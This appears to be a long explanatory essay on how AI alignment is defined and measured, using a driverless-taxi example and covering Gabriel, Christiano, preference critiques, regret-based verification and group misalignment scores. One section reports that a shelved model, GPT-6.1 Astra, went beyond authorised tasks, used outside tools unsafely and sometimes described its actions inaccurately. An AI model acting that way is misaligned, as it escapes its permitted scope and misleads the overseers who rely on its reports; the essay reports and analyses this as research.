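Suppose an anxious passenger gets into a driverless taxi at three in the afternoon and says "get me to the airport as fast as possible". Her flight leaves at six. The taxi's software has unusually good information. On earlier trips, she told the car to slow down whenever it went above 90 kilometres an hour. The airline has just announced a two-hour delay, which she hasn't heard about. She has mentioned that she skipped lunch. The quickest legal route passes a school as children are leaving.

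| What the system matches | Gabriel's definition: the system does... | What the taxi does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "what I instruct it to do" | Breaks the speed limit and arrives in 25 minutes |
| Expressed intentions | "what I intend it to do" | Takes the quickest legal route, past the school, in 32 minutes |
| Revealed preferences | "what my behaviour reveals I prefer" | Stays below 90 and arrives in 40 minutes |
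| Informed preferences | "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed" | Tells her about the delay and takes her home to wait |
| Interests | "what is in my interest, or what is best for me, objectively speaking" | Stops for a meal, whether or not she wants one |
| Values | "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society" | Goes round the school and arrives in 36 minutes |

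Few people want a system that follows instructions literally. Gabriel cites a program trained to maximise its score in the racing game *CoastRunners*, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A human taxi driver told to go "as fast as possible" knows to stay within the law, but Gabriel warns that software may need a complete model of human language and customs to work out what people mean from what they say.

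Intentions can be mistaken too, as when the passenger intends to hurry for a plane that isn't leaving yet. People also form intentions slowly, so a system that works much faster than they do will face choices that nobody has formed an intention about.

Her past behaviour could correct for what she says in a panic, but it has several possible explanations. She may have slowed the car because she feared a crash, felt carsick or had plenty of time that day. Each explanation implies a different speed this afternoon. Past behaviour also reveals least about rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and learn to want little when they have never had much.

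Matching a passenger's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew everything relevant, would solve the problem of the delayed flight. But nobody can observe these preferences, so designers have to estimate them. Informed preferences can also be harmful, since a perfectly informed passenger might be hurrying to the airport to attack someone.

A system that promoted a user's interests would not help her harm herself, but it would also overrule her on matters such as whether to stop for lunch. Gabriel's own objections are that something can be good for a person and still be wrong, as stealing sometimes is, and that knowing a person's interests doesn't settle how to weigh them against other people's.

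Gabriel prefers values, partly because a moral principle can combine the other candidates. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they wish unless they harm somebody else. A taxi that followed it would do what the passenger intends, except where that endangers the children. The difficulty is deciding which principles to use and who chooses them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also finds Gabriel's definition too vague to put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use in making choices, leaving out those that are only a means to something else. This passenger may want to catch the plane only so that she can be with her sister tonight, and designers could learn this by asking her.

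### A model that went beyond its instructions

Instructions set limits as well as tasks, and a system can break those limits while making good progress on the task. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back with them. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately.

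Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

These findings come from the company's own tests. OpenAI had reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, was better than an older model at staying within its authorised scope, so a newer model can get worse at this even as it becomes more capable. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

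### Trying and succeeding

Suppose the city has two airports. The taxi sets off immediately for the one the passenger used last time, which is the wrong one today.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano would probably still call this taxi aligned. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he says an AI system is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this intent alignment in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

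Christiano gives the example of an assistant who goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, although H prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what H wants, whatever that is, which philosophers call the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, H would have to want the specific thing the assistant is trying to do, which is to buy apples. Christiano's definition requires only the *de dicto* reading. An aligned assistant would also try to find out what H wants, taking into account how much the decision matters, how sure the assistant is and how annoying a question would be. The taxi should have asked the passenger "which airport?" because the question takes three seconds and could save her flight. Christiano allows that an aligned system may also misjudge when to ask.

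Other definitions require the system to succeed in doing what the person wants. The lecture slides *AI Alignment and LLMs* (Wood-Thomas, 2022) quote Kenton and colleagues' question of how to create an agent that "behaves in accordance with what a human wants". A taxi that goes to the wrong airport does not meet this definition, whatever the reason for the error.

The argument for separating motive from competence is that faults in each need different fixes, as with the navigation assistant. The owner of a second, hypothetical taxi takes money from a petrol station to send cars past it. The station happens to be on the quickest road to the right airport, so this taxi delivers the passenger in 32 minutes. That is better than the first taxi did, but when a faster road opens, the second taxi will keep driving past the petrol station, however good its map is.

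Christiano argues that a definition requiring success would bring in many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. Knowing more about H makes an assistant better, he says, but not more aligned. This resembles Lee and See's distinction between trusting a machine's purpose and trusting its performance, both of which a passenger needs when choosing a taxi.

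The definition is weak because nobody knows exactly what "trying" means for a program, and Christiano himself calls the definition "extremely imprecise". He rejects the simple answer that a program tries to achieve whatever its designers trained it to maximise. He points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people don't try to have as many children as possible.

It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a different aim, as it was with the video company that may have misread its user's behaviour. One could object that helping people work out what they want is as urgent as building a system that tries to do it, and that Christiano's division makes this help look like only a question of skill.

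### The case against preferences

Christiano finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". Many researchers take it to mean H's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call this approach preference matching, under which a system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. They think preference matching is the wrong standard for a general assistant.

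One of their reasons is that engineers usually represent preferences by giving each outcome a single score, which assumes that a person can rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose the passenger can't decide whether to fly to her sister's wedding or stay with her sick father. A £10 discount on the ticket wouldn't settle the matter, although it would if she valued the two options equally. She doesn't value them equally, but she doesn't value one above the other either, so no pair of scores can represent her preferences.

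Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences aren't basic, because people form them from reasons and values. The passenger prefers a fast car because she wants to catch a plane, and she loses that reason once she hears of the delay. A score that engineers derive from hurried trips to the airport would be a poor guide to her wishes on a Sunday drive. People's values also change over the years, and preferences alone don't show whether a system should serve the earlier values or the later ones. A system shouldn't help people act on some preferences, such as a wish to hurt somebody.

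They accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how much time they would give up for comfort. A score might therefore work well enough for the taxi as long as only the passenger's time and comfort are at stake.

For broader systems, they propose norms suited to the system's role. A good assistant doesn't treat its guess about what a person wants as certain. It helps with hard choices without claiming to have the best answer, respects the person's values without manipulating them, and takes account of other people. They argue that developers already train chatbots in roughly this way. People who rate chatbot answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their ratings reflect a standard more than what each rater personally wants.

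The proposal works well for the taxi. A good taxi driver would ask which airport, mention the delay, keep to the speed limit, take care near the school and leave lunch to the passenger, and no single row of the table covers all of these.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) accepts that a reward function may not be the best way to encode norms, but argues that it can express any behaviour designers want, although the score may have to depend on earlier events as well as the present situation. For example, designers could deduct points whenever the taxi conceals a delay. This answers the claim that a score can't produce the right conduct, but designers still need a source for the norms.

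A more serious problem is that somebody has to define the role. In the flight-booking experiment in the previous section, a company's instructions encouraged a chatbot to favour airlines that paid commission. The company could say that the chatbot's role was to sell, and that a good salesperson mentions the expensive flight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that everyone with a stake in a system, including customers, should negotiate its norms. That would prevent the company from defining the role by itself, but only if somebody organised the negotiation and the company had to accept the result.

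### When both sides adapt

In most definitions of alignment, the person has a goal and the system adapts to it. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue for a two-way version in which people also adapt to AI. They follow Gabriel in taking human values as the main target of alignment.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who uses an AI coding assistant. At first she accepts its suggestions quickly. After some turn out to be wrong, she wants explanations and checks the code more carefully. She relaxes when the assistant proves reliable again. Her preferences depend on her past experience with the assistant, so her opinion of a single answer is an incomplete guide to how it should behave.

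They therefore propose judging the whole sequence of work. Over $T$ steps, the total to maximise is the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{AI};\tau_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t^{H}$ and $a_t^{AI}$ are what the person and the AI system do, $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before, and $r$ scores the result.

Chen and colleagues note that an action people like at the time can lead to worse work later, for instance by encouraging them to rely on the system too much. Suppose a programmer uses two assistants for ten tasks each. The first always hands over finished code, and she rates each answer 9 out of 10. The second often stops to ask questions, and she rates each answer 7. The first earns 90 points in total and the second 70. But she has stopped reading the first assistant's code, and in the sixth task she misses an error. If repairing it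 takes 30 points off the total, the first assistant's score drops to 60, which is lower than the second's.

In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) go further and want the system to influence the person deliberately. Their model divides the situation into the state of the task, which the system can observe, and the person's state of mind, which it must estimate from cues such as speech or posture. The system receives one reward for progress on the task and another for the person's satisfaction. A robot might therefore work more slowly for a while to repair a user's trust.

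Their evidence is preliminary. Students were told to steer a four-legged robot around obstacles either competently or incompetently. Observers who hadn't heard the instructions rated how competent the robot seemed, and their ratings agreed fairly closely with the instructions (correlation 0.69). People's opinions of a robot evidently depend on how it moves. But a person controlled the robot throughout, so the study didn't test whether a machine could adapt to people or repair their trust.

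### Changing what the person wants

A system's goals can come to match a person's because either the system or the person has changed. If a system is rewarded for satisfying people and can also influence what satisfies them, it may get the reward more easily by changing the people.

Tsoi and colleagues draw on research in which satisfaction depends on how an outcome compares with what the person expected, and losses count for more than gains. Suppose a passenger gains one point for every minute she arrives earlier than the taxi estimated and loses two for every minute later. If the taxi estimates 32 minutes and takes 32, she gains nothing. If it estimates 50 and takes 40, she gains 10 points, although the trip is eight minutes longer. The second trip matches her wishes better only because the inflated estimate lowered her expectations.

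Tsoi and colleagues recognise that a system able to influence people for good can use the same ability to manipulate them, a danger they call "influential inseparability". They reply that systems influence people anyway, and that designers have to model this influence before they can limit it, perhaps by restricting how quickly a system may raise someone's trust. This is a good argument for measuring influence but a weaker one for rewarding it, because a system with an accurate model of someone's trust is also better equipped to exploit it, and the safeguards are left to future work.

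It wouldn't be sensible to forbid the taxi from ever influencing what the passenger wants. News of the delay also changes what she wants, and she would be annoyed if the taxi withheld it. The inflated estimate is objectionable because it is false and the taxi benefits from her believing it.

In many cases it is less clear whether a system should match a person's earlier goals or her later ones. Suppose a music app plays a listener opera every evening until she loves it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when someone's values really change, the later ones needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. If we judge the app by what she wanted at the start, it failed her, but so would anyone who helped her acquire a new taste. Judging it by what she wants now gives the app credit for a wish that it produced. Asking whether she approves of the change doesn't settle the matter, because the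 app has already changed the person answering. It would help to know whether she asked for something new, whether she could easily have switched the opera off, and whether the app's owner earns more from opera.

### Whose goals

Even a perfect account of what the passenger wants would leave out other people with a legitimate interest in what the taxi does. Perhaps her employer is paying for the trip and has asked for the road without a toll, which takes ten minutes longer. The company that developed the software wants to avoid a lawsuit, and the children outside the school want to get home.

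*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also find ways to include other people's preferences, goals and well-being. There are six things a system could match and four parties it could match them for, so a company that calls its taxi aligned could mean any of 24 things.

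One traditional answer is to add everyone's preferences together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain the theorem behind it, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person, and the system too, ranks uncertain outcomes consistently enough to give each outcome $x$ a score, and that all of them agree about the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does too. Then the system's score must be a weighted sum of the people's scores:

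$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the sum requires comparing benefits between people, which needs a moral justification that mathematics can't provide. They also doubt that the preferences companies collect are the right ones to add. If a company asked users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted stories, most might say yes. Adding up their answers would leave out the stories' authors, who might deserve a veto. A city gives schoolchildren similar protection when it closes the street outside their school to through traffic at three o'clock, regardless of how many passengers this delays.

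They also think it unrealistic to expect a company with investors and competitors to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially. They would prefer many systems with different norms, each agreed on by the people affected. A taxi company could start by consulting its passengers through its app, but it would have to reach the parents outside the school separately, since they may never have used the app.

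## How a match of goals is measured

A taxi company that has consulted its passengers and the parents outside the school still needs a way to check how closely its taxis' goals match those people's goals. Researchers can compare the weights that a person and a system give to each outcome, or work out how much the person loses through the system's choices. They can also check whether the result is what the person expected when giving the instruction, or score the conflicts within a group of people and machines. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

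### Comparing weights

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a reconnaissance mission in which a person searches a series of sites, any of which may hide a threat. At each site, a program recommends whether to use an armoured robot, and the person decides. The robot keeps the person safe but takes time to deploy.

Bhat and colleagues point out that most research on machines that take trust into account assumes one reward function, which the person and the machine share. In their task, each has its own:

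$$R=-w\,h-(1-w)\,c$$

Here $h$ is harm, $c$ is lost time, and $w$ is the weight on health, between 0 and 1. Meeting a threat without protection causes 10 units of harm, and deploying the armoured robot takes 10 units of time.

If the probability of a threat is $p$, going in unprotected has an expected loss of $10pw$, while protection has a certain loss of $10(1-w)$. Protection is therefore the better choice when

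$$w>\frac{1}{1+p}$$

When the probability of a threat is 0.7, anyone whose weight on health is above 0.588 should use the armoured robot. At a probability of 0.3, only those above 0.769 should.

The simplest measure of alignment is the difference between the person's weight $w$ and the program's. If the person's is 0.60 and the program's is 0.90, the difference is 0.30. Bhat and colleagues varied both weights in a simulation to see how the combination affected trust.

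*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) states that matching the two reward functions guarantees alignment in a task like this one, where the person and the robot choose between the same actions. Matching is not enough when they do separate jobs. For example, a person searching a building and a drone guarding it might give her safety the same weight but still leave the back door unwatched because each relies on the other to cover it.

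Weights also depend on the units. If the designers recorded the same injury as 100 units of harm instead of 10, a person whose preferences hadn't changed would have a weight of about 0.13 instead of 0.60. Comparing weights therefore means little unless both parties score the same outcomes in the same units. The comparison also requires knowing the person's weight, which Bhat and colleagues' program estimates from her choices.

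### What the system's choices cost

Regret is how much worse the system's choice is than the best available choice, judged by the person's own reward function. It can be zero even when the system's reward weights are far from the person's.

At a site where the probability of a threat is 0.7, the person with a weight of 0.60 has an expected loss of 4.2 if she goes in unprotected and a loss of 4.0 if she uses the armoured robot, so she prefers the robot. A program with a weight of 0.90 also recommends the robot, so she has nothing to regret if she follows its recommendation.

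Suppose a person has a weight of 0.55 and a program has a weight of 0.62. By her weight, the loss is 3.85 if she goes in unprotected and 4.5 if she uses the robot, so she prefers to go in unprotected. By the program's weight, the losses are 4.34 and 3.8, so it recommends the robot. If she follows the advice, her regret is 0.65, although the two weights differ by only 0.07.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, build a definition of alignment on regret. They call a system $\epsilon$-value aligned with a person if

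$$V_R^*(s)-V_R^{\pi'}(s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every situation } s$$

In this formula, $R$ is the person's reward function and $\pi'$ is the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward she could expect from situation $s$ onwards, and $V_R^{\pi'}(s)$ is the reward she can expect if the system acts. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest regret she will accept, and alignment is exact when $\epsilon = 0$.

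The words "for every situation" make a large difference to the two pairs:

| | Weights 0.60 (person) and 0.90 (program) | Weights 0.55 (person) and 0.62 (program) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in weights | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Regret when the threat probability is 0.7 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Worst regret at any threat probability | 3.33 | 1.13 |
| Average regret if all threat probabilities are equally common | 0.93 | 0.12 |

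The person with a weight of 0.60 wants the armoured robot only when the probability of a threat is above 0.67, but her program recommends it from 0.11 upwards. At a probability of 0.4, for example, using the robot gives her a loss of 4.0, compared with an expected loss of 2.4 from going in unprotected. The pair with similar weights disagrees only when the probability is between about 0.61 and 0.82.

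A tester who accepted a regret of up to 0.5 and looked only at sites with a threat probability of 0.7 would approve the program with the distant weight and reject the one with the close weight. A tester who accepted a regret of up to 2 but checked every threat probability would do the opposite. Both would have calculated correctly. If the mission consists of sites where a threat is very likely, the program with a weight of 0.90 won't harm its user, and she would be wrong to reject it because of its weight. If nobody knows what the next mission will be like, the weights are the better guide.

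To calculate regret, a tester needs the person's reward function, the consequences of each choice and a list of the situations that will arise. Any error in the reward function carries over into the result. For example, a video company that treated viewing time as enjoyment would calculate zero regret for a user who watched until one in the morning, even though she wished she had stopped earlier. Regret is also measured in the units of each person's own scores, so the two columns in the table are comparable only because both people score the same losses with weights that sum to 1.

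People also judge advice by how it turned out, while Brown and colleagues' definition uses expected results. Suppose the person and the program both have a weight of 0.90 and the probability of a threat is 0.3. Using the robot means a loss of 1.0, while going in unprotected has an expected loss of 2.7, so the program rightly recommends the robot. But seven out of ten sites have no threat, and there the person sees only that she lost time for nothing. In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, this kind of judgement could keep a very cautious person's trust low even when the program is equally cautious.

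### A driving test for machines

Brown and colleagues want a "driver's test", a short set of questions a person could use to check whether any given machine is aligned with her. The obvious design is to put the machine in a few situations and see whether it does the right thing.

The person with a weight of 0.60 might try this at two sites, one where the probability of a threat is 0.1 and another where it is 0.7. She should go straight in at the first and use the armoured robot at the second. Every program with a weight between 0.588 and 0.909 gets both right, including the one with a weight of 0.90. If she then takes the 0.90 program on a mission where most probabilities are around 0.4, it will give her bad advice nearly every time.

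She would learn much more from two sites where the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.67, on either side of the point where her own choice changes. Only programs with weights between about 0.599 and 0.602 get both right. She can therefore learn more from two well-chosen questions than from a hundred ordinary ones, but she has to know her own weight to choose them.

This reasoning works only if the program consistently maximises some reward function made up of the same outcomes as hers. Brown and colleagues make this assumption, which they call rationality, because it lets a tester predict what a machine will do in situations she hasn't tried. Without it, she could infer nothing from correct answers at 0.66 and 0.67 about what the program does at 0.4. Even in a situation she has tried, the machine might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify exact alignment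 from a machine's actions alone. In the extreme case, a machine's reward function gives every outcome zero, so every action scores the same, and the machine could pass the whole test by luck.

Testers can do better if the machine reports its preferences between whole courses of action. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a simulated robot crosses an island to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each square of land and 50 for each square of water. Testers need only two questions to verify any rational robot: whether it prefers reaching the goal to walking on, and whether it prefers crossing land to crossing water. Shortcut tests that checked only what the robot would do at particular squares sometimes passed misaligned robots.

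They also tried the approach in a driving simulator. When a computer played the person, so that her reward function was known exactly, the best tests classified every system correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 percent. The pilot is too preliminary to establish how well such tests could work, but the lower accuracy suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding out what the person wants.

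### Measuring real people

Nobody can look up a real person's weights. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that designers have trouble telling whether a reward function is correct even after writing it. The paper uses "reward alignment" to mean how accurately the function encodes a person's preferences.

Sanneman's MIT doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), proposes four metrics of reward alignment for cases where researchers may not have direct access to the person's true reward function. Sanneman validated the metrics in an experiment with people, then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which measurements rise and fall together. The analysis pointed to two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's reward features and weights are to the machine's. Policy alignment is how similar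 their policies are for a given reward function.

A person and a program can have the same weights and act differently because they reason differently. Suppose both give health a weight of 0.60, but the person treats a 70 percent chance of a threat as if it were 50 percent. She calculates an expected loss of 3.0 from going in unprotected and 4.0 from using the robot, so she goes in, while the program recommends the robot. They have perfect feature alignment but poor policy alignment. A researcher who measured only her choices would probably conclude that she cares less about her health than the program does.

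Very few proposed measures of alignment have gone through the kind of check that Sanneman and Shah (2023) carried out in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*. One experiment can't settle how many components alignment has in every task, but it gives designers a reason to report more than one number. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* also recommends treating the evaluation of alignment as a problem in its own right, and calls for more research that includes people.

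Measuring the two components separately also helps a person decide what to correct. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) argues that people can teach a machine faster if they understand where it has misread their reward function. To do this, they must first understand the machine's reward function, which takes effort. In later experiments, Sanneman found that giving people complete information about the function added to their workload. Explanations that grouped the details into broader ideas were a promising compromise, provided that the groups suited the task and the person. A reconnaissance program's reward function with two weights is easier to explain than a driverless taxi's, which may have dozens.

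### What the person expected

A person's instructions can also be misleading because she has false beliefs about what the machine can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) study this problem in *Goal Alignment*. In their example, a person asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot takes the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. The person wanted good leaves but didn't think to say so.

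Their definition treats a goal as a list of facts that should be true at the end. Let $G^H$ be the goal that the person states and $G^*$ the goal that she really has. The stated goal is misaligned if the machine could carry out some series of actions $\pi$ for which

$$T(\pi,I^R,D^R)\supseteq G^H\quad\text{but}\quad T(\pi,I^R,D^R)\not\supseteq G^*$$

$I^R$ is the starting situation as the machine represents it, $D^R$ is its model of what its actions do, and $T$ gives the facts that are true afterwards. A request is misaligned if the machine can fully carry it out without doing everything the person wants. For example, "Make tea" is misaligned because the robot can make tea with bad leaves.

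The person may also explain how she would like the robot to do the job. She tells it to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up and take the good leaves. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow her plan. But if it has a model of her beliefs, it can work out what she expects the plan to achieve: she will have tea, the tea will be made with the good leaves, and the ladder will be next to the cupboard. Her real goal must be among these results. The robot can ask whether she cares about the ladder and, if she says no, look for another way to reach the good leaves.

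Mechergui and Sreedharan tested a program that chooses such questions. For the tea, it needed an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems it needed none, because it found a plan that achieved everything on the list. No people took part in these tests. In the standard problems, the researchers used the original goal as the hidden one and gave the program a copy with an item deleted at random. They also gave the program full access to the simulated person's beliefs about it. A real robot would have to guess those beliefs, and a wrong guess could lead it to leave something the person wanted off the list.

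The definition is also very strict, because a request is misaligned if even one way of fulfilling it is bad. The person would never think to say that the tea should contain water, so if the robot could make the tea with something else, her request would be misaligned, even if the robot had used water every day for years. The definition is therefore useful for finding gaps in an instruction, but it is a poor way to judge a machine that fills those gaps sensibly.

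The definition also has no term for a goal that the machine's owner has added. The flight-booking assistant that earned commission could meet the request "book me a flight to Rome" with a ticket at twice the price. Under this definition, the fault would lie in the request, because the traveller did not say that she wanted to avoid overpaying.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a follow-up, extends the idea to reward functions. It represents a person's expectations as limits on how often the machine should be in particular situations, such as "never" for an unsafe one. A reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is best under it, given how the machine really works, would break one of those limits.

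Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a machine that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one, but the machine's supervisor has confused the two. She will consider a reward function correct if it favours the switch she believes is safe, even though it leads the machine to the unsafe outcome, and she will reject a function that leads to the safe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function for a machine to discover. The example depends on rewarding the machine for pressing a particular switch. If the supervisor could reward it for reaching the safe outcome instead, a machine that knew which switch led there would press the right one. Designers can avoid some of these errors by rewarding outcomes instead of actions, but only where they can describe the outcome and the machine can recognise it.

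In the reconnaissance task, a measure based on expectations can also disagree with measures based on weights and regret. Suppose the person and the program both have a weight of 0.60, and the armoured robot's weak battery means that deploying it will take 20 units of time. Only the program knows this. At a threat probability of 0.7, the person expects the program to recommend the robot, so that she will not get hurt. With the longer delay, using the robot has a loss of 8.0, while going in unprotected still has an expected loss of 4.2, so the program recommends going in. The weights match and her regret, calculated with the same weights, is zero, but she faces a 70 percent chance of a harm that she expected to avoid.

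When she learns about the battery, she may agree with the program. In that case, the two only had different information, as with the driver who didn't know about the overturned lorry. But she may be horrified, and realise that a weight of 0.60 never reflected how much she minds getting hurt. It seemed right only because it led to the choice she wanted when the robot was quick. The broken expectation would then have revealed an error in her weight, which the other two measures treat as correct.

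### A score for a group

The measures so far compare one person with one machine. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a score for any mixture of people and AI systems, which they adapted from a model of controversy in human populations. It has three ingredients: who the parties are, what each wants on a given issue, and how much each cares about that issue. For $n$ parties and one issue, the score is

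$$M=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}c_{ij}\sqrt{w_iw_j}}{n(n-1)}$$

The conflict $c_{ij}$ between the goals of parties $i$ and $j$ runs from 0, when the goals are fully compatible, to 1, when they exclude each other. The weights $w_i$ and $w_j$, also between 0 and 1, measure how important the issue is to each party. In effect, the formula multiplies each pair's conflict by a middle value of their weights and averages the results. If everyone gives the issue full weight, $M$ is the probability that two parties picked at random have incompatible goals. When there are several issues, Kierans and colleagues average the scores across them.

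They apply it to a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. When the customer orders groceries, she wants convenience at a low price, and the other two want sales, which mostly fits. Late at night, the recommender leads her to buy clearance holiday items that she doesn't need. Their figures for household shopping are:

| Pair | Conflict | Weights | Conflict × middle weight |
|---|---|---|---|
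| Customer and shop | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Shop and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.42. The score is 0.09 for groceries and 0.26 for both issues together. The model's main strength is that it scores each issue separately, because the same customer and program can agree in the afternoon and conflict at midnight. The overall score hides that difference.

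The shop's goal of clearing its stock also conflicts with its recommender's goal of maximizing the bill. A measure that compared the recommender's goal only with the customer's would miss this conflict.

### The pedestrian, the passenger and the car

On the news site Stuff, one of the researchers describes a case where an accident is likely and a pedestrian wants a self-driving car to brake hard, while its passenger would prefer it to swerve. The paper puts numbers on a simpler case with a pedestrian and a car but no passenger. It has eight issues, such as hitting a pedestrian, running a red light and driving at an unsuitable speed. Both parties want to avoid all of these, but they may disagree about how. Kierans and colleagues took the car's weights for the issues from the penalties in a driving-simulator competition and estimated the pedestrian's.

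Suppose the car and the pedestrian conflict completely on all eight issues. On the collision, the car's weight is 0.50 and the pedestrian's is 0.99, which gives a score of 0.70. The pedestrian cares little about the other seven issues, whose scores range from 0.05 to 0.24. The average score for all eight is 0.21.

A pedestrian and a car that is about to hit her are in total conflict, but their misalignment score is half that of the three parties in the shop over holiday decorations. Kierans and colleagues attribute the low scores to the many issues with low weights. In a population of 500 cars and 500 pedestrians, the score falls to 0.11, because about half of all pairs are two cars or two pedestrians, which don't conflict.

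Adding the passenger reveals another difficulty, which is that the score, like the payoff correlation for the two hospitals, doesn't show who gets their way. Suppose that all three parties give full weight to how the car avoids the accident, and that the car can't both brake and swerve. The pedestrian wants it to brake, and the passenger wants it to swerve. Whichever it does, it agrees with one of them and disagrees with the other. Two of the three pairs therefore conflict and the score is 0.67 in both cases, although the difference would matter considerably to the pedestrian.

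Unequal weights can distinguish the two cases. If the passenger's weight is only 0.25, the score is 0.33 when the car brakes and 0.50 when it swerves, so braking looks better. But the score also depends on who counts as a party. Adding seven bystanders with no opinion about how the car should stop would add many pairs without conflict and reduce a score of 0.67 to 0.04, without changing anything for the pedestrian.

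### What the simulations found

Kierans and colleagues also ran simulations with up to 1,000 parties. Scores varied widely in small groups and became more stable as the groups grew. They were highest when the parties were evenly divided between opposing goals, and lower when most parties shared one goal. The peak rose with the number of goals. For $k$ goals that exclude one another, the peak in a large group approaches $(k-1)/k$, which is 0.50 for two goals and 0.75 for four.

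These results show that the formula behaves as its designers intended, though some of the results follow directly from the algebra. They are not evidence about how real groups behave, because the researchers assigned the goals, often at random. They do help in interpreting scores, because they show that a score depends on the size of the group. Two parties with opposite goals score 1, while a large crowd split evenly between the same two goals scores about 0.50, so a family's score and a city's are not comparable.

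Another simulation reduced the importance that one group of parties gave to an issue. When only two goals were in conflict and one side stopped caring, the misalignment disappeared. This result is reasonable for people who really don't mind, but Gabriel observed that people who have never had much may learn to want little. A city could also improve its score by wearing down residents until they stop objecting to traffic. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out power relations and captures the parties' goals at only one point in time, although researchers could repeat the measurement.

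The score also requires knowing every party's goal on every issue, how important it is to them, and how much each pair of goals conflicts. According to the account on Stuff, surveys could supply the human part of this information, but the goals of today's large language models are much harder to learn. The numbers in the shopping case are the researchers' own illustrations. A shop that scored itself could rate the conflict between its recommender and the customer at 0.3 instead of 0.9, which would lower the household score from 0.42 to 0.27 without changing any recommendations.

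## What misaligned goals do to trust and reliance

A shopper using a shop's recommender sees a product and a price, but not the score researchers would give the misalignment between her goals and the recommender's. She then decides whether to trust the suggestion and whether to buy. To learn how differing goals affect such decisions, researchers have changed a machine's goal, or what people believe about it, and recorded how people respond. Only a few such experiments exist, and several used students or paid online participants.

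### Cruise control with other priorities

*Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads* (Verberne, Ham and Midden) describes two experiments on adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates by itself. In the first, 57 people judged systems that either shared their driving goals or didn't, and found those that did more trustworthy. But safety was one of the goals, and a system that gives safety a low priority sounds dangerous to nearly everyone. Participants may therefore have objected to the danger rather than to the difference in goals.

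In the second experiment, which left out safety, 61 people ranked three goals: comfort, saving fuel and arriving quickly. They then read descriptions of three cruise control systems, each showing the system's ranking alongside their own. The two rankings were the same for half the participants and reversed for the rest, so someone whose top goal was arriving quickly read about systems that ranked it last.

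Participants rated the systems that shared their goals 4.40 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.95 for the others. On an acceptability scale from −2 to +2, the averages were 0.58 and −0.10. The acceptability result is fairly strong (p < 0.01). The trust result is weaker because it was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

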